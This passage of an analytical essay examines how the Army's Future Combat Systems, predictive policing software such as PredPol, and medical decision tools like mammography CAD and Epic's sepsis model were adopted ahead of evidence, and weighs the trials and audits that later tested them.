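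RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned after the cancellation, found that the two most important capabilities, transport by C-130 and real-time intelligence, had the weakest technical foundations. The Army's war games had strengthened belief in the concept instead of testing it. Estimates of the vehicles' weight rose past 19 tons during development, but the Army never officially dropped the C-130 requirement. It also scaled back its plans for combining intelligence, although the vehicles' lighter armor depended on that capability.

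The vehicles would still have armor, to stop what got past a system for destroying incoming rockets. But in 2009 GAO reported that the last of four planned versions of the armor would not reach readiness level 6 until 2014, a year after the planned decision to begin production.

### "Irreversible momentum"

The Army won the Pentagon's approval to start development before the program was ready. In April 2004, GAO told Congress that Army officials acknowledged this and also acknowledged that fielding the first brigade by 2010 was an ambitious goal. The officials had gone ahead to create "irreversible momentum", which Army leaders considered essential to changing the Army's culture.

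The early start had some justification. A large organization can delay a reform indefinitely by asking for more proof, and Shinseki retired in June 2003, weeks after development began, so a slower start would have left the reform to his successors. But momentum that nobody can reverse also protects a program from bad test results. The officials' statement is unusually direct evidence that optimism about the technology was not the only reason for the early start.

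The Army disputed the criticism, arguing that developing the parts at the same time would help them work together, according to Nextgov's *Army, GAO clash on FCS* (2004). An Army source quoted in *Report Army Future Combat in Peril Generals Knew All Along* (2004) said the Army had "fully briefed" Congress on the risks at the outset. Representative John Spratt nevertheless told an Army general that he could not think of a system "more fraught with risk" in his 23 years in Congress.

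Congress added to the momentum by requiring the Army to field the program's cannon early. GAO found that the first 18 production cannons would not meet the program's minimum requirements and could be used only for training. It warned that once a factory was building them, the need to keep it busy could be used to justify producing the other vehicles too. Subcontractors fell behind on the cannon partly because they were urgently building heavily armored trucks to protect troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

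The size of the Future Combat Systems budget also made the program's failure hard for most Army leaders to accept. For fiscal year 2006 the Army asked for $3.4 billion for it, which GAO calculated was 65% of the Army's proposed spending on programs at that stage of development. The Army later proposed postponing upgrades to its existing tanks and infantry vehicles to pay for the program, the kind of trade that Kendrick Kuo warns against in his theory of harmful innovation.

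Boeing had a vendor's interest in the program it managed. With its partner SAIC, it ran the whole program as "lead system integrator", helping to set requirements and choose suppliers, and it also developed two important pieces of software. RAND found that the contract paid much of Boeing's fee early and tied it to completing program events, such as reviews, rather than to how well the equipment worked. The contract thus rewarded a proxy for performance. RAND also thought that Boeing had generally met expectations, and that the Army controlled so many decisions that it could hardly have blamed Boeing for poor results.

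Warnings about technical problems in Future Combat Systems spread slowly. Officials told RAND that a "propaganda campaign" had promised more than the program could deliver, which made it hard to retreat from those promises. For several years, managers of two separate radio and network programs barred their engineers from speaking to colleagues on Future Combat Systems because they feared that word of technical problems would spread. Some of the program's reviewers had worked on it themselves. These accounts come largely from people looking back on a failure, who may remember more doubts than they expressed at the time, but the restriction on engineers would have delayed warnings regardless of what anyone privately believed.

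The Secretary of Defense's office could have asked for better evidence. Paul Francis, who led GAO's work on the program, said in Nextgov's *Future Combat Systems* (2009) that the office did not actively oversee the program until its last two years.

### The readiness ratings, 2003–2009

GAO's standard called for every critical technology to reach level 7, a near-final prototype working in realistic conditions, before development began. The Army's ratings, which GAO compiled in March 2009, show how far the program fell short. The last column gives the share of the development budget that the Army had spent, or planned to spend, by the end of each fiscal year.

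| Date | Level 7 or above | Level 6 | Level 5 or below | Total | Development budget spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 52 | 1% |
| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 | 46 | 27% |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 44 | 39% |
| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 | 44 | 61% |

The share of technologies at level 6 or above rose from 19% to 91%, partly because the Army removed eight technologies from the list. Progress from level 6 to level 7 was much slower. After almost six years, three technologies had reached level 7, and the Army's schedule called for the other 41 to reach it by 2013.

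Even the level 6 ratings were uncertain. Independent reviewers had not yet confirmed 13 of them. In 2008 reviewers had suggested that the Army supply more evidence for its ratings of three technologies, all parts of the radio network that the rest of the program depended on.

The program's estimated cost rose along with the ratings. The Army put it at $92 billion in 2003 and $159 billion in 2009, and both estimates covered 14 systems and enough brigades for about a third of the active force. The estimate of the software required grew from 34 million lines of code to more than 100 million. In weapons programs generally, GAO found that development costs rose by an average of 4.8% when technologies were mature at the start and 34.9% when they were not. This is better evidence than GAO's comparison of four products, though more ambitious programs probably start with less mature technology and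 also run into more trouble for other reasons.

The ratings also didn't address the central question of whether a brigade that saw more could safely carry less armor. GAO reported that, as of March 2009, the Army had simulated the concept but had not attempted anything close to a field demonstration. The first large test of the network was due in 2012, by which time the Army would have settled the vehicles' designs.

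### Why the Pentagon canceled it

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the program that summer. Gates said the designs did not reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan, where roadside bombs had become a leading killer of American troops. RAND agreed, concluding that the Army had kept the same operating concept as the wars changed, even though no intelligence it could then achieve would replace physical protection. Later official assessments of threats to the vehicles still did not give insurgents and roadside bombs top priority.

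By then the Army had spent about 60% of the development budget, or about $18 billion if the budget was still near the 2005 estimate of $30 billion. This was far less than the cost of buying the whole force, and the Army never sent a brigade to war with the system. The review that Congress had ordered for 2009 had made the lack of evidence harder to ignore. Still, GAO had recommended in 2004 that the Army consider proving the network before starting the vehicles, which would have tested the riskiest assumption at a fraction of the cost.

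A real need for faster deployment, combined with the resource incentive, the career incentive and the wish to look like the most successful companies of the 1990s, explains the Army's early commitment to Future Combat Systems better than rivalry with a foreign army, which explains little. In 2004 John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a research group, said the program's delays probably did not matter militarily because American forces were so far ahead of any other.

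### Effects-based operations

Joint Forces Command had meanwhile promoted a planning method called effects-based operations, which it also tried out in Millennium Challenge. Planners start with the effect they want, such as leaving an enemy unable to coordinate its air defenses, and work back to the action most likely to cause it. The idea drew on the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, in which planners realized they could shut down an air-defense center without destroying it.

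The command's version went much further, calling for analysts to map an enemy's political, military, economic and social life as a system of connected points, predict how a strike or sanction at one point would affect the others, and choose actions accordingly. This required the complete picture that network-centric warfare promised and a reliable theory of how societies react.

General James Mattis, who took over U.S. Joint Forces Command in late 2007, ended its use of effects-based operations in an August 2008 memorandum. He wrote that the method assumed war was more predictable than it is and required knowledge of the enemy that nobody could obtain. He also thought it encouraged headquarters to control too much and replaced clear orders with confusing jargon. He cited Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, where the Israeli army had adopted similar ideas and many of its officers had not understood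 their orders.

Air Force officers objected that Mattis had condemned a sound principle because of one command's elaborate version of it. Mattis did accept that analysts could usefully trace effects through closed systems such as power grids. He rejected the method on the basis of experience and argument rather than a trial, which is also how it had been adopted. The command dropped it only after a new commander arrived who had no stake in it.

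### Which parts survived

The Army tried to save the most advanced pieces of Future Combat Systems by giving them to existing brigades. In 2010 it canceled a launcher for hitting distant targets after its missiles missed four of six targets in a trial by soldiers. It kept a small robot that troops could send into buildings. In 2011 the Pentagon canceled the vehicle radio that was to carry much of the network. GAO reported in 2010 that the Army was preparing a new ground combat vehicle, which the Army canceled in 2014.

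Link 16 and Blue Force Tracker lasted and spread, and supporters could fairly say that these systems proved the network idea. Cebrowski, who by then directed the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, called progress in Afghanistan and Iraq encouraging in the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*. But AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, noted that the Iraq war had not settled how well the concept would work against an equally capable opponent. Thomas Barnett of the Naval War College had also objected, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Seven Deadly Sins of Network-Centric Warfare*, that the concept neglected operations short of war, which he thought the military was most likely to face.

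Blue Force Tracker used positions reported by friendly vehicles, and Link 16 carried tracks of aircraft that radar could already detect. Future Combat Systems needed sensors that could find people who were hiding, reliably enough that soldiers could give up their armor.

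## Predictive policing, 2008 to the present

American police departments began buying forecasting software around the time the Pentagon was giving up on Future Combat Systems. Predictive policing means using past data to forecast where crime is likely, or who is likely to be involved, so that officers can intervene before it happens. William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), began promoting the idea in 2008. The Nation's *What Amazon Taught the Cops* credits a symposium he organized in 2009 with making the term fashionable.

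### Recession budgets and federal grants

The financial crisis made predictive policing attractive to police chiefs, whose budgets were shrinking and whose largest expense was officers' pay. In *Predictive Policing*, an article in the magazine Police Chief, Beck and McCue (2009) asked what police could learn from Wal-Mart and Amazon about fighting crime in a recession. Charlie Beck became chief of the LAPD that November, and Colleen McCue ran a company that sold predictive analytics services. They began by complaining that departments had "to do more with less", and promised that new tools would let departments put officers where crime was about to happen.

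Wal-Mart had already served the Pentagon as a model for networked warfare, and it became an example for police too. The company had found that demand for duct tape, bottled water and strawberry Pop-Tarts rises when a major storm is forecast, so it could stock them in advance. But burglars, like enemies in war, can react to being watched. Patrols are meant to deter them, but deterrence makes crime forecasts hard to check, because a crime that officers prevented looks the same in the records as one that was never going to happen.

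The early evidence was thin. *Predictive Policing* (2010), an article from the Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, reported that police in Richmond, Virginia, studied gunfire from past New Year's Eves, sent officers to the likely places on New Year's Eve 2003 and saw random gunfire fall by 47%. That was one night in one city, with no comparison group. At a symposium on predictive policing, Tom Casady, the police chief of Lincoln, Nebraska, called the Richmond method "pretty basic stuff" that police had been doing for years. Another panelist, George Gascón of San Francisco, liked the idea because departments could fight crime "with less". A police chief who spoke there wrote in a blog post, *Predictive policing* (2009), that people were touting it "as the next big thing".

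The National Institute of Justice planned to test predictive policing before spreading it. Its call for applications, *Predictive Policing Demonstration and Evaluation Program* (2009), required departments to design projects that an independent evaluator could measure from the start. The National Institute of Justice (2009) awarded a total of $1,150,845 in seven planning grants, to Boston, Chicago, New York and Los Angeles among others, and set aside almost as much, $1,084,846, for the evaluator. Nobody had arranged a comparable evaluation for SAGE or for body counts. But the call also let applicants work with vendors that supplied "free" software to demonstrate it, and the vendors went ahead without waiting for the evaluation.

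### Customers as salesmen

The best-known vendor was PredPol, of Santa Cruz, California. *Who Benefits from the Crime?* (Benbouzid 2016) reports that two local entrepreneurs approached George Mohler, a mathematician, and Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist, in 2010 to turn the researchers' publicly funded work into a business. Investors put in $1.3 million in 2012 and $2.4 million in 2014.

PredPol offered low prices in exchange for publicity. Alhambra, a city near Los Angeles, bought the software in 2012 for $27,500. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013), citing SF Weekly's reporting, describes a contract in which the city agreed to provide testimonials, introduce other agencies to the product, host their visits and take part in joint press conferences. Benbouzid reports that Modesto got 60% off on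 similar terms. A police chief's endorsement under such a contract was weak evidence that the software worked, but chiefs elsewhere had little other evidence.

The company also advertised a 13% fall in crime in the LAPD's Foothill division from the year before. That amounted to about one fewer crime a day. Techdirt pointed out that crime in a district often changes that much from one year to the next.

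Some departments held back. San Francisco's chief had praised the idea in 2009, and PredPol invited the department early to try the product, but it had still not signed a contract by late 2013. Susan Merritt, the department's chief information officer, doubted that the software worked and asked why it could not predict homicides. New York's police agreed to a trial under PredPol's *Predictive Analytics Test Project Gift Agreement*, supplied seven years of crime complaints, and later built their own system. Both departments were large and had technical staff who could question a sales pitch. A city the size of Alhambra was less likely to have such staff.

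By about 2015, almost 60 departments used PredPol, according to a press report cited in Ferguson's *Policing Predictive Policing* (2017). Ferguson, a law professor, argues that criminal justice agencies have long tended "to adopt predictive technologies regardless of effectiveness". The first published randomized trial had appeared only in 2014.

### How the forecast works

PredPol adapted its model from the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model in seismology, in which each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. Burglary can follow a similar pattern, because a burglar who succeeds on one street may return to it.

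Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the version they tested. They divided a city into squares of 150 meters. For each square, the expected number of crimes per day at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω* exp(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the background rate, the crime a square would have without aftershocks. The sum adds a boost for each past crime, where *tᵢ* is the time of crime *i*. One crime triggers *θ* further crimes on average, and *ω* sets how fast the boost fades.

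Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.1 crimes a day and had one burglary two days ago, with *θ* = 0.3 and *ω* = 0.1. The boost starts at 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 crimes a day. After two days it has been multiplied by exp(−0.2), or 0.82, which leaves about 0.025, so the expected rate is 0.125. The table compares this square with three others. The numbers are invented, and much higher than in most real squares, to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

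| Square | Background | Recent burglaries | Expected crimes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | One, two days ago | 0.125 |
| B | 0.13 | None | 0.130 |
| C | 0.10 | Two, one and two days ago | 0.152 |
| D | 0.02 | One, yesterday | 0.047 |

Square B ranks above square A even though nothing has happened in B lately, and yesterday's burglary in square D barely raises D's ranking. A crime analyst who sends patrols to the sites of last night's burglaries would choose different squares.

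The computer has to estimate the three quantities because nobody can observe which crimes are aftershocks. It starts with a guess and uses it to split each crime into a background share and an aftershock share. If another burglary happened in square A now, the split would be 80% background (0.1 out of 0.125) and 20% aftershock. The computer then recalculates the quantities from these shares and repeats both steps until the quantities stop changing. In the trials, it did this at four o'clock each morning using the past 365 days of crime reports, then ranked the squares and marked the top 20 on a map for each shift.

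The importance of the aftershocks is disputed. Benbouzid asked David Marsan, a French seismologist whose work had influenced PredPol's, to try his own algorithm on burglaries in Chicago. In Marsan's best model, earlier burglaries triggered only 1.7% of later ones, and he doubted that such a model could beat a simple smoothed map of past burglaries. He used his own code because PredPol would not release its software, and he tested only one city and one type of crime. But the company's own trial supports his doubts. Of the boxes the algorithm chose on one day, 97% appeared again the next day and 62% were still there 30 days later, so most of the forecast was a list of places that had a lot of crime all year.

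### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the first, an algorithm and a police analyst each picked 20 boxes per shift, and the researchers counted the crimes that later occurred in each set when officers were not using it. The table shows the share of all targeted crimes that fell in each method's boxes.

| Area | Algorithm | Analyst | Ratio | Land covered by boxes |
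|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 1.4 | 0.11% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 1.7 | 0.12% |
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.2 | 1.32% |

The algorithm beat the analysts in all three places, probably not by chance, but it still missed at least nine crimes in ten. Its advantage may have come from using a longer crime history. Los Angeles analysts focused on recent crimes, and only 27% of the boxes they chose in Southwest appeared again on the next day their boxes were in use. The algorithm also easily beat automatic maps of the past three and seven days, but Mohler and colleagues did not compare it with a plain map of the past year, which would have been a harder test. They do cite earlier studies of historical data in which statistical models outperformed standard maps.

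The second test measured whether the forecasts reduced crime. On 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three LAPD divisions received either the algorithm's boxes or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. The test counted crime across each whole division, so crime that moved to nearby streets would still be included.

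Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%. The figure comes from comparing the number of crimes each day with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, that meant 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week than the 58 estimated if officers had spent no time in the boxes. The 7.4% therefore compares patrolling the algorithm's boxes with patrolling no boxes. On analyst days, the association was about half as strong and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two associations was smaller than its standard error, so it could also have been due to chance.

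Patrol time was not random, because officers went to the boxes when they had no calls to answer. A day with many crimes would leave them less time there, so crime and patrol time would move in opposite directions even if the patrols deterred nobody.

Because the map used each day was chosen at random, the safest comparison is between crime counts on algorithm days and analyst days. Divisions averaged about 7.8 crimes on algorithm days and 7.7 on analyst days, though the Southwest figures leave out some shifts. In Foothill, which PredPol advertised as a success, the average was 5.6 on both. The trial found no advantage for the algorithm, but with daily counts ranging from 1 to 18, it could easily have missed a small one.

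Mohler and Brantingham had founded PredPol, and three other members of the team sat on its board of advisers. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial, and PredPol's sales literature listed one of them, Sean Malinowski of the LAPD, as a contact. The team disclosed the PredPol stakes and published enough detail for readers to recalculate the results, which is more than most vendors did.

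### Independent trials in Shreveport, Chicago and Philadelphia

The federal program produced its first independent result in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. Officials paired six police districts by crime level and randomly chose one district in each pair to receive predictive maps, which marked blocks with at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. The other three districts used the existing method, maps of recent crimes. Both groups had money for overtime patrols.

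RAND evaluated the trial and found no significant difference in property crime after seven months. Property crime fell by about 40 offenses per district in the forecast group and by 24 in the control group. The 16-crime gap had a standard error of 54, so the result was compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The trial could reliably detect only a drop in crime of about 30% or more. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* rates the study as rigorous and lists it as showing no evidence of an effect, but the trial was too imprecise to rule one out.

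RAND's interviews and work logs were more informative than the crime totals. The monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy never took place. Two districts that patrolled heavily and questioned residents about recent break-ins had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months. Overtime then fell from about 1,200 hours a month to 400, and the gain disappeared. Officers who received new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were, and they valued the extra patrol time more than the forecasts.

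Chicago, which had received one of the planning grants, used the method on people. Its Strategic Subject List ranked residents by their estimated risk of involvement in a shooting, initially calculated from their links to homicide victims through past arrests. Commanders were to offer those on the list social services and warn them about the consequences of violence. In 2016, Jessica Saunders and two RAND colleagues published an evaluation of the 2013 version, which named 426 people. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year had been on the list.

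Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the evaluators suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects after shootings. The list was meant to protect the people on it as well as restrain them, but the evaluation found a clear effect only on arrests. Ferguson had warned that police were taking an approach based on careful research into repeat burglary and applying similar logic to violent crime and to individuals without equivalent research.

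In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups in an experiment they published in 2021. In one group, commanders told officers about the forecast areas at roll call. A second group sent a marked car to patrol those areas, a third sent an unmarked car, and the fourth policed as usual. The roll-call briefings and unmarked cars showed no useful effect. With marked cars, property crime in the forecast areas was 31% lower than expected. That difference was not statistically significant, because so few crimes happen in a few small squares in one shift, and the researchers thought it too small to affect crime across a district.

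The Philadelphia experiment tested what officers should do with a forecast, not whether the software chose better places than an analyst would have. Police had known for years that visible patrols help in high-crime places. In an earlier experiment in the same city, which Mohler and colleagues cite, foot patrols had cut crime by 23% in hot spots chosen from three years of ordinary records.

### Feedback loops

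Police records show only the crimes that someone reported or an officer noticed. If software sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, and those officers record more crimes there, the next forecast will rank the same places even higher.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, into PredPol's published algorithm, according to The Markup (2021), a nonprofit news site. Surveys suggest that people of all races use drugs at similar rates, but the algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods, where police had made most of their earlier drug arrests. Lum and Isaac estimated that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, the forecasts concentrated further on the same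 areas.

In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues modeled the process as an urn with balls of two colors, one for each neighborhood. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that neighborhood and put the ball back, adding another of the same color if they find a crime. If one neighborhood has slightly more crime, its color eventually takes over the urn and it receives nearly every patrol, however small the difference. If the two have equal crime, only luck can even out an unequal start.

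An example with invented numbers shows what happens when residents also report crimes. Two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but the records list 60 past crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Each day, the department sends its one spare patrol to the neighborhood with the longer record, and the patrol finds one crime there. In the last two rows, residents of each neighborhood also report three crimes a day.

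| After 100 days | First neighborhood | Second neighborhood | First neighborhood's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting records | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Patrol discoveries only | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Residents' reports only | 360 | 340 | 51% |
| Both | 460 | 340 | 58% |

Residents' reports make the records more accurate, but the first neighborhood still looks more dangerous than it is and still gets every patrol. In Ensign and colleagues' model, reports also weakened the feedback loop without removing it. Their remedy was to count a smaller share of the crimes police discovered in places they had patrolled more heavily.

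PredPol's defenders replied that its model ran mostly on residents' reports. According to Santa Cruz Works' *PredPol*, the company left out drug offenses, prostitution and other crimes that officers record mainly through their own stops from the beginning. The Los Angeles trials did use only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and a burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. But the claim does not hold for everything the company sold. In a July 2012 email to San Francisco's police, a PredPol representative listed drug crime among the offenses the company predicted.

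Benbouzid accepts that the records come more from victims than from arrests, but sees a different problem with relying on victims' reports. People who distrust the police, or expect nothing from them, report fewer crimes, so the software would send protection to neighborhoods whose residents call and overlook victims elsewhere. Which of the two problems is worse depends on the crimes a department feeds into the model and on what its officers do when they arrive, since a patrol may reassure residents on one street and search young men on another.

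Some police records were false or documented unlawful stops. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined 13 places whose police had used or developed predictive tools while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful practices. They argue that forecasts built on such records would repeat the harm.

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined where PredPol sent officers, using 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies that the company had left unsecured online. The areas targeted most had more Black, Latino and poor residents, and some received predictions every day, while many whiter and richer areas went years without one. This does not show that the forecasts were wrong, because poorer areas may have had more of the crimes in question. A 2018 study by PredPol's founders found that the racial makeup of arrests in Los Angeles was about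 the same whether officers followed the algorithm or human analysts. Both methods relied on the same police records, so the comparison could miss any bias they shared.

### Audits and abandonment

Kent Police, which had taken part in the trials, dropped PredPol in 2018. A senior officer said that it had predicted crime locations well but that it was hard to show the force had reduced crime by using it. The trial data support both statements. Vice's *Dozens of Cities Have Secretly Experimented With Predictive Policing Software* found that Livermore, California, was also letting its contract lapse.

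In March 2019 the LAPD's inspector general reported on the department's data-driven programs. The department had supplied the best evidence for PredPol, but after about seven years of use the office could not determine whether the software had reduced crime, partly because the records of how long officers had spent in the boxes were unreliable. A separate program, LASER, had given officers lists of supposed chronic offenders, and nearly half the people on them had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The department ended LASER that spring. It gave up PredPol in April 2020, and the chief cited the cost during the pandemic. A tight budget had also been one of the reasons for adopting the software.

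Chicago retired its list in November 2019. The city's inspector general then criticized the scores as unreliable and noted that they could count arrests that never led to a conviction. Santa Cruz, PredPol's home city, banned predictive policing in June 2020, weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Two years later The Markup obtained 23,631 of its 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and checked them against crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%.

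That number sounds worse than the 4.7% from Los Angeles partly because it measures something else. The Los Angeles figure is the share of crimes that fell inside a box, while the Plainfield figure is the share of boxes that contained a crime. Measured the Plainfield way, the Southwest trial had 46 successes in as many as 4,680 boxes, or about 1%. The software may have done worse in Plainfield, but in both cities any given box was unlikely to contain a crime. The Plainfield analysis also didn't compare the software with an analyst or an ordinary map. Its practical use is in judging how officers spend their time, since a patrol that visited 200 boxes there could expect to find a crime in fewer than one of them.

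Accuracy may also have mattered less to police managers than to critics. Benbouzid describes how PredPol combined its map with location data from patrol cars. A box stayed red until a car passed through it, and turned green when officers had spent enough time there. Time in the box became a proxy measure for public safety. Supervisors could see whether officers were doing preventive work, which was useful to them even if the box was in the wrong place. The Nation likewise called predictive policing more a management strategy than a way of fighting crime.

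### The return in 2025 and 2026

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, but SoundThinking, a police technology company that already sold a rival forecasting product, hired its engineers. Many British forces had never stopped using predictive policing. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of UK forces had used some kind of predictive system.

In August 2025 the British government announced a national crime map that would use AI to forecast where offenses were likely. It committed £4 million to prototypes, due by April 2026, and set 2030 as the date for a working system. The map would combine records from police, local councils and social services. More data might improve the forecasts, but social services records describe the people officials already watch, which could create another feedback loop.

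In 2022 a team led by Ishanu Chattopadhyay at the University of Chicago reported that its model predicted crimes in Chicago a week ahead with about 90% accuracy. This meant that, given one place and week with a crime and one without, the model ranked them correctly about nine times in ten, not that nine in ten predicted crimes occurred. The team tested the model on past records, without any officers acting on its forecasts, so the result showed better forecasting but not whether using the forecasts reduces crime more than using an ordinary map of past crimes. None of the field trials, including those in Shreveport and Los Angeles, had shown that it does.

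The case for the British map therefore rests mainly on an older and better-supported finding, that crime concentrates in a few places and that patrols there help. A police force needs only a spreadsheet to act on that finding. But interest in AI had grown enormously since the earlier programs were abandoned, and a government that wanted to look modern had reason to revive the idea as AI.

Officials also renamed projects that made predictions about individuals. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice was studying how to identify people likely to kill. The ministry had renamed the study from the "Homicide Prediction Project" to "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", and said it was only research. In February 2025 a European Union ban took effect on systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit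 a crime. The ban does not cover place-based forecasts.

The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the Border Patrol was using license-plate cameras across the United States to track drivers, with an algorithm that flagged suspicious routes. Local police then stopped some of these drivers for minor reasons such as speeding or tinted windows. A wrongly flagged driver would probably never find out, so complaints could not reveal how often the algorithm was wrong.

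## Automated decisions in welfare and medicine since 1998

Since the late 1990s, clinics, hospitals and welfare agencies have also adopted software that helps make decisions about people. Many clinics earned extra payments for using it, and welfare agencies expected it to save money. Fear of competitors explains little of this adoption.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches a mammogram for possible signs of breast cancer, such as masses and tiny calcium deposits. The radiologist first reads the image alone, then reconsiders it after seeing the software's marks. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998.

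Early results were promising. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study in which radiologists found 41 cancers unaided and eight more after seeing the software's marks, a gain of 19.5%. The share of women they called back for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But radiologists may look less carefully the first time if they know software will check their work, so the study could not show how many cancers they would have found without it.

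Fewer than 5% of clinics used computer-aided detection (CAD) at first, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. Low fees had left a shortage of radiologists who specialized in mammograms, and by 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, was paying extra for mammograms read with CAD. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* reports that by 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year. By 2016 more than 92% of facilities that offered digital mammography had it.

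Two large studies then compared results with and without CAD. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) used records of 222,135 women screened at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of them introduced CAD during the study, and the table shows the results at those seven before and after. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied 323,973 women and 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009.

| Study | Measure | Without CAD | With CAD |
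|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton | Share of cancers detected | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Fenton | Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman | Share of cancers detected | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Lehman | Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 91.4% | 91.6% |

In Fenton's study of computer-aided detection (CAD), the rise in cancers detected could have been due to chance, but the rise in false alarms, about 30 more for every 1,000 women screened, was not. Biopsies rose by about 20%. In Lehman's study, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. Neither study assigned CAD at random, but Lehman's team also compared the same 107 radiologists' readings with and without CAD, and the radiologists missed more cancers when they used it.

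False marks probably explain much of the failure. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports one or two per case. About five women in 1,000 have a cancer, so a radiologist who screens 1,000 women must dismiss 1,000 to 2,000 false marks to benefit from a few true ones.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) did better in Britain, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A large trial there found that one reader with CAD did about as well as two without it, so the software could save a radiologist's time. American clinics usually had one reader, so CAD added a step to their work and a fee they could charge. In 2017 Medicare included the CAD fee in its general payment for a mammogram.

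Newer AI readers learn to recognize cancer from large collections of scans, while CAD relied on features that engineers had chosen by hand. The evidence for them is also much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, whereas in standard screening two radiologists read every mammogram.

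AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. A gap of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that AI did no worse on this measure, not that it did better, so AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, overstates the result. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group may also have grown too slowly to cause harm.

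MASAI was the only randomized trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The trial is weaker evidence for the United States, where usually only one reader examines each mammogram, so AI would save less work.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can treat more successfully if they recognize it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model that used a patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, many without checking how well it worked on their own patients.

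Payment was only part of the reason hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model. The health news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms. But Medicare had also required hospitals to report on their sepsis care since 2015, and medical guidelines strongly recommended screening. The model was easy to adopt because the hospitals already ran Epic's software.

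Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC, also the measure behind the Chicago crime model's 90%, is how often a model ranks a true case above a false one, so random guessing would score 0.5. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where the model's AUC was 0.63. It produced alerts in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients (12%) had sepsis. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, 67% of the total. Only 183 alerts were for patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly.

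The model looked more useful than it was because it counted an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

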